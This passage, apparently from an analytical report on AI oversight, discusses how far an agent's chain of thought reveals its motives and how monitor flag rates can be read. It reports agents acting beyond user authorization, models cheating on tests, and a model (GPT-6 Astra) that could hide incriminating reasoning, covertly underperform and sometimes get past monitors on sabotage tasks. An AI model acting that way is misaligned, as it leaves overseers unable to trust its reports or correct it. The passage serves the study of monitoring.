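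A model's reasoning can also show whether a violation was deliberate or a misunderstanding. One agent in the Hugging Face attack wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." METR's progress report for June to August 2025 similarly describes models that cheated in its tests even though their chains of thought showed they knew the cheating went against users' intentions.

An observer can use Bayes' rule to work out how much an agent's reasoning reveals about its motive. Suppose the observer gives even odds to two motives for searching private files, learning about the scorer and stealing solutions. An agent with either motive would search the files, so seeing the search leaves the odds even. Suppose also, for illustration, that an agent that wants to learn about the scorer mentions it in its reasoning 90% of the time, and one that wants solutions does so 30% of the time. If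 the agent mentions the scorer, the probability that it wants to learn about the scorer rises to 75%. But if agents that want solutions also mention the scorer 90% of the time, perhaps to hide their motive, the odds stay even.

A model's reasoning is useful evidence only if its content depends on what the model is pursuing. A model produces its reasoning, just as it produces its actions, and if it expects to be judged, it may write for the judge. The agents in the Hugging Face attack seemed to think that the scorer would look at their actions but not their reasoning. That makes their reasoning more believable, though METR isn't sure why they thought the scorer wouldn't look at it.

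Newer models may make this evidence less reliable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released with GPT-6 Astra in September, reports that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. In adversarial tests it could deliberately underperform without being detected, and on certain sabotage tasks it sometimes got past OpenAI's monitors.

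These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to avoid detection, so they show what Astra can do rather than what it usually does. OpenAI found no sign that Astra was hiding reasoning inside ordinary text. But the company says the results show the need for ways to audit models that don't rely on the chain of thought.

The tests may be unreliable for the same reason. Transformer, a publication about AI, quotes OpenAI's more detailed system card as saying that if Astra tried to underperform covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it". The system card also warns that a misaligned model could mislead researchers about how easy it is to monitor. OpenAI attributes little or none of the decline to a new technique called recurrent depth, but the commentary *GPT-6 Astra: the system card, alignment and what comes next* doubts this.

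If a model becomes harder to monitor, good results become harder to interpret. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol did. Suppose Sol misbehaved in 2% of tasks and the monitor caught half of those cases, flagging 1% of all tasks. A flag rate of 0.5% for Astra could mean that it misbehaved half as often and the monitor was just as good at catching it, or that it misbehaved as often as Sol and the monitor caught only a quarter of the cases. In OpenAI's other tests, Astra was also better at staying within its authorised scope, which favours the first explanation. To separate the two, researchers would need tasks where they can establish what the model did without relying on the monitor or the model's own account.
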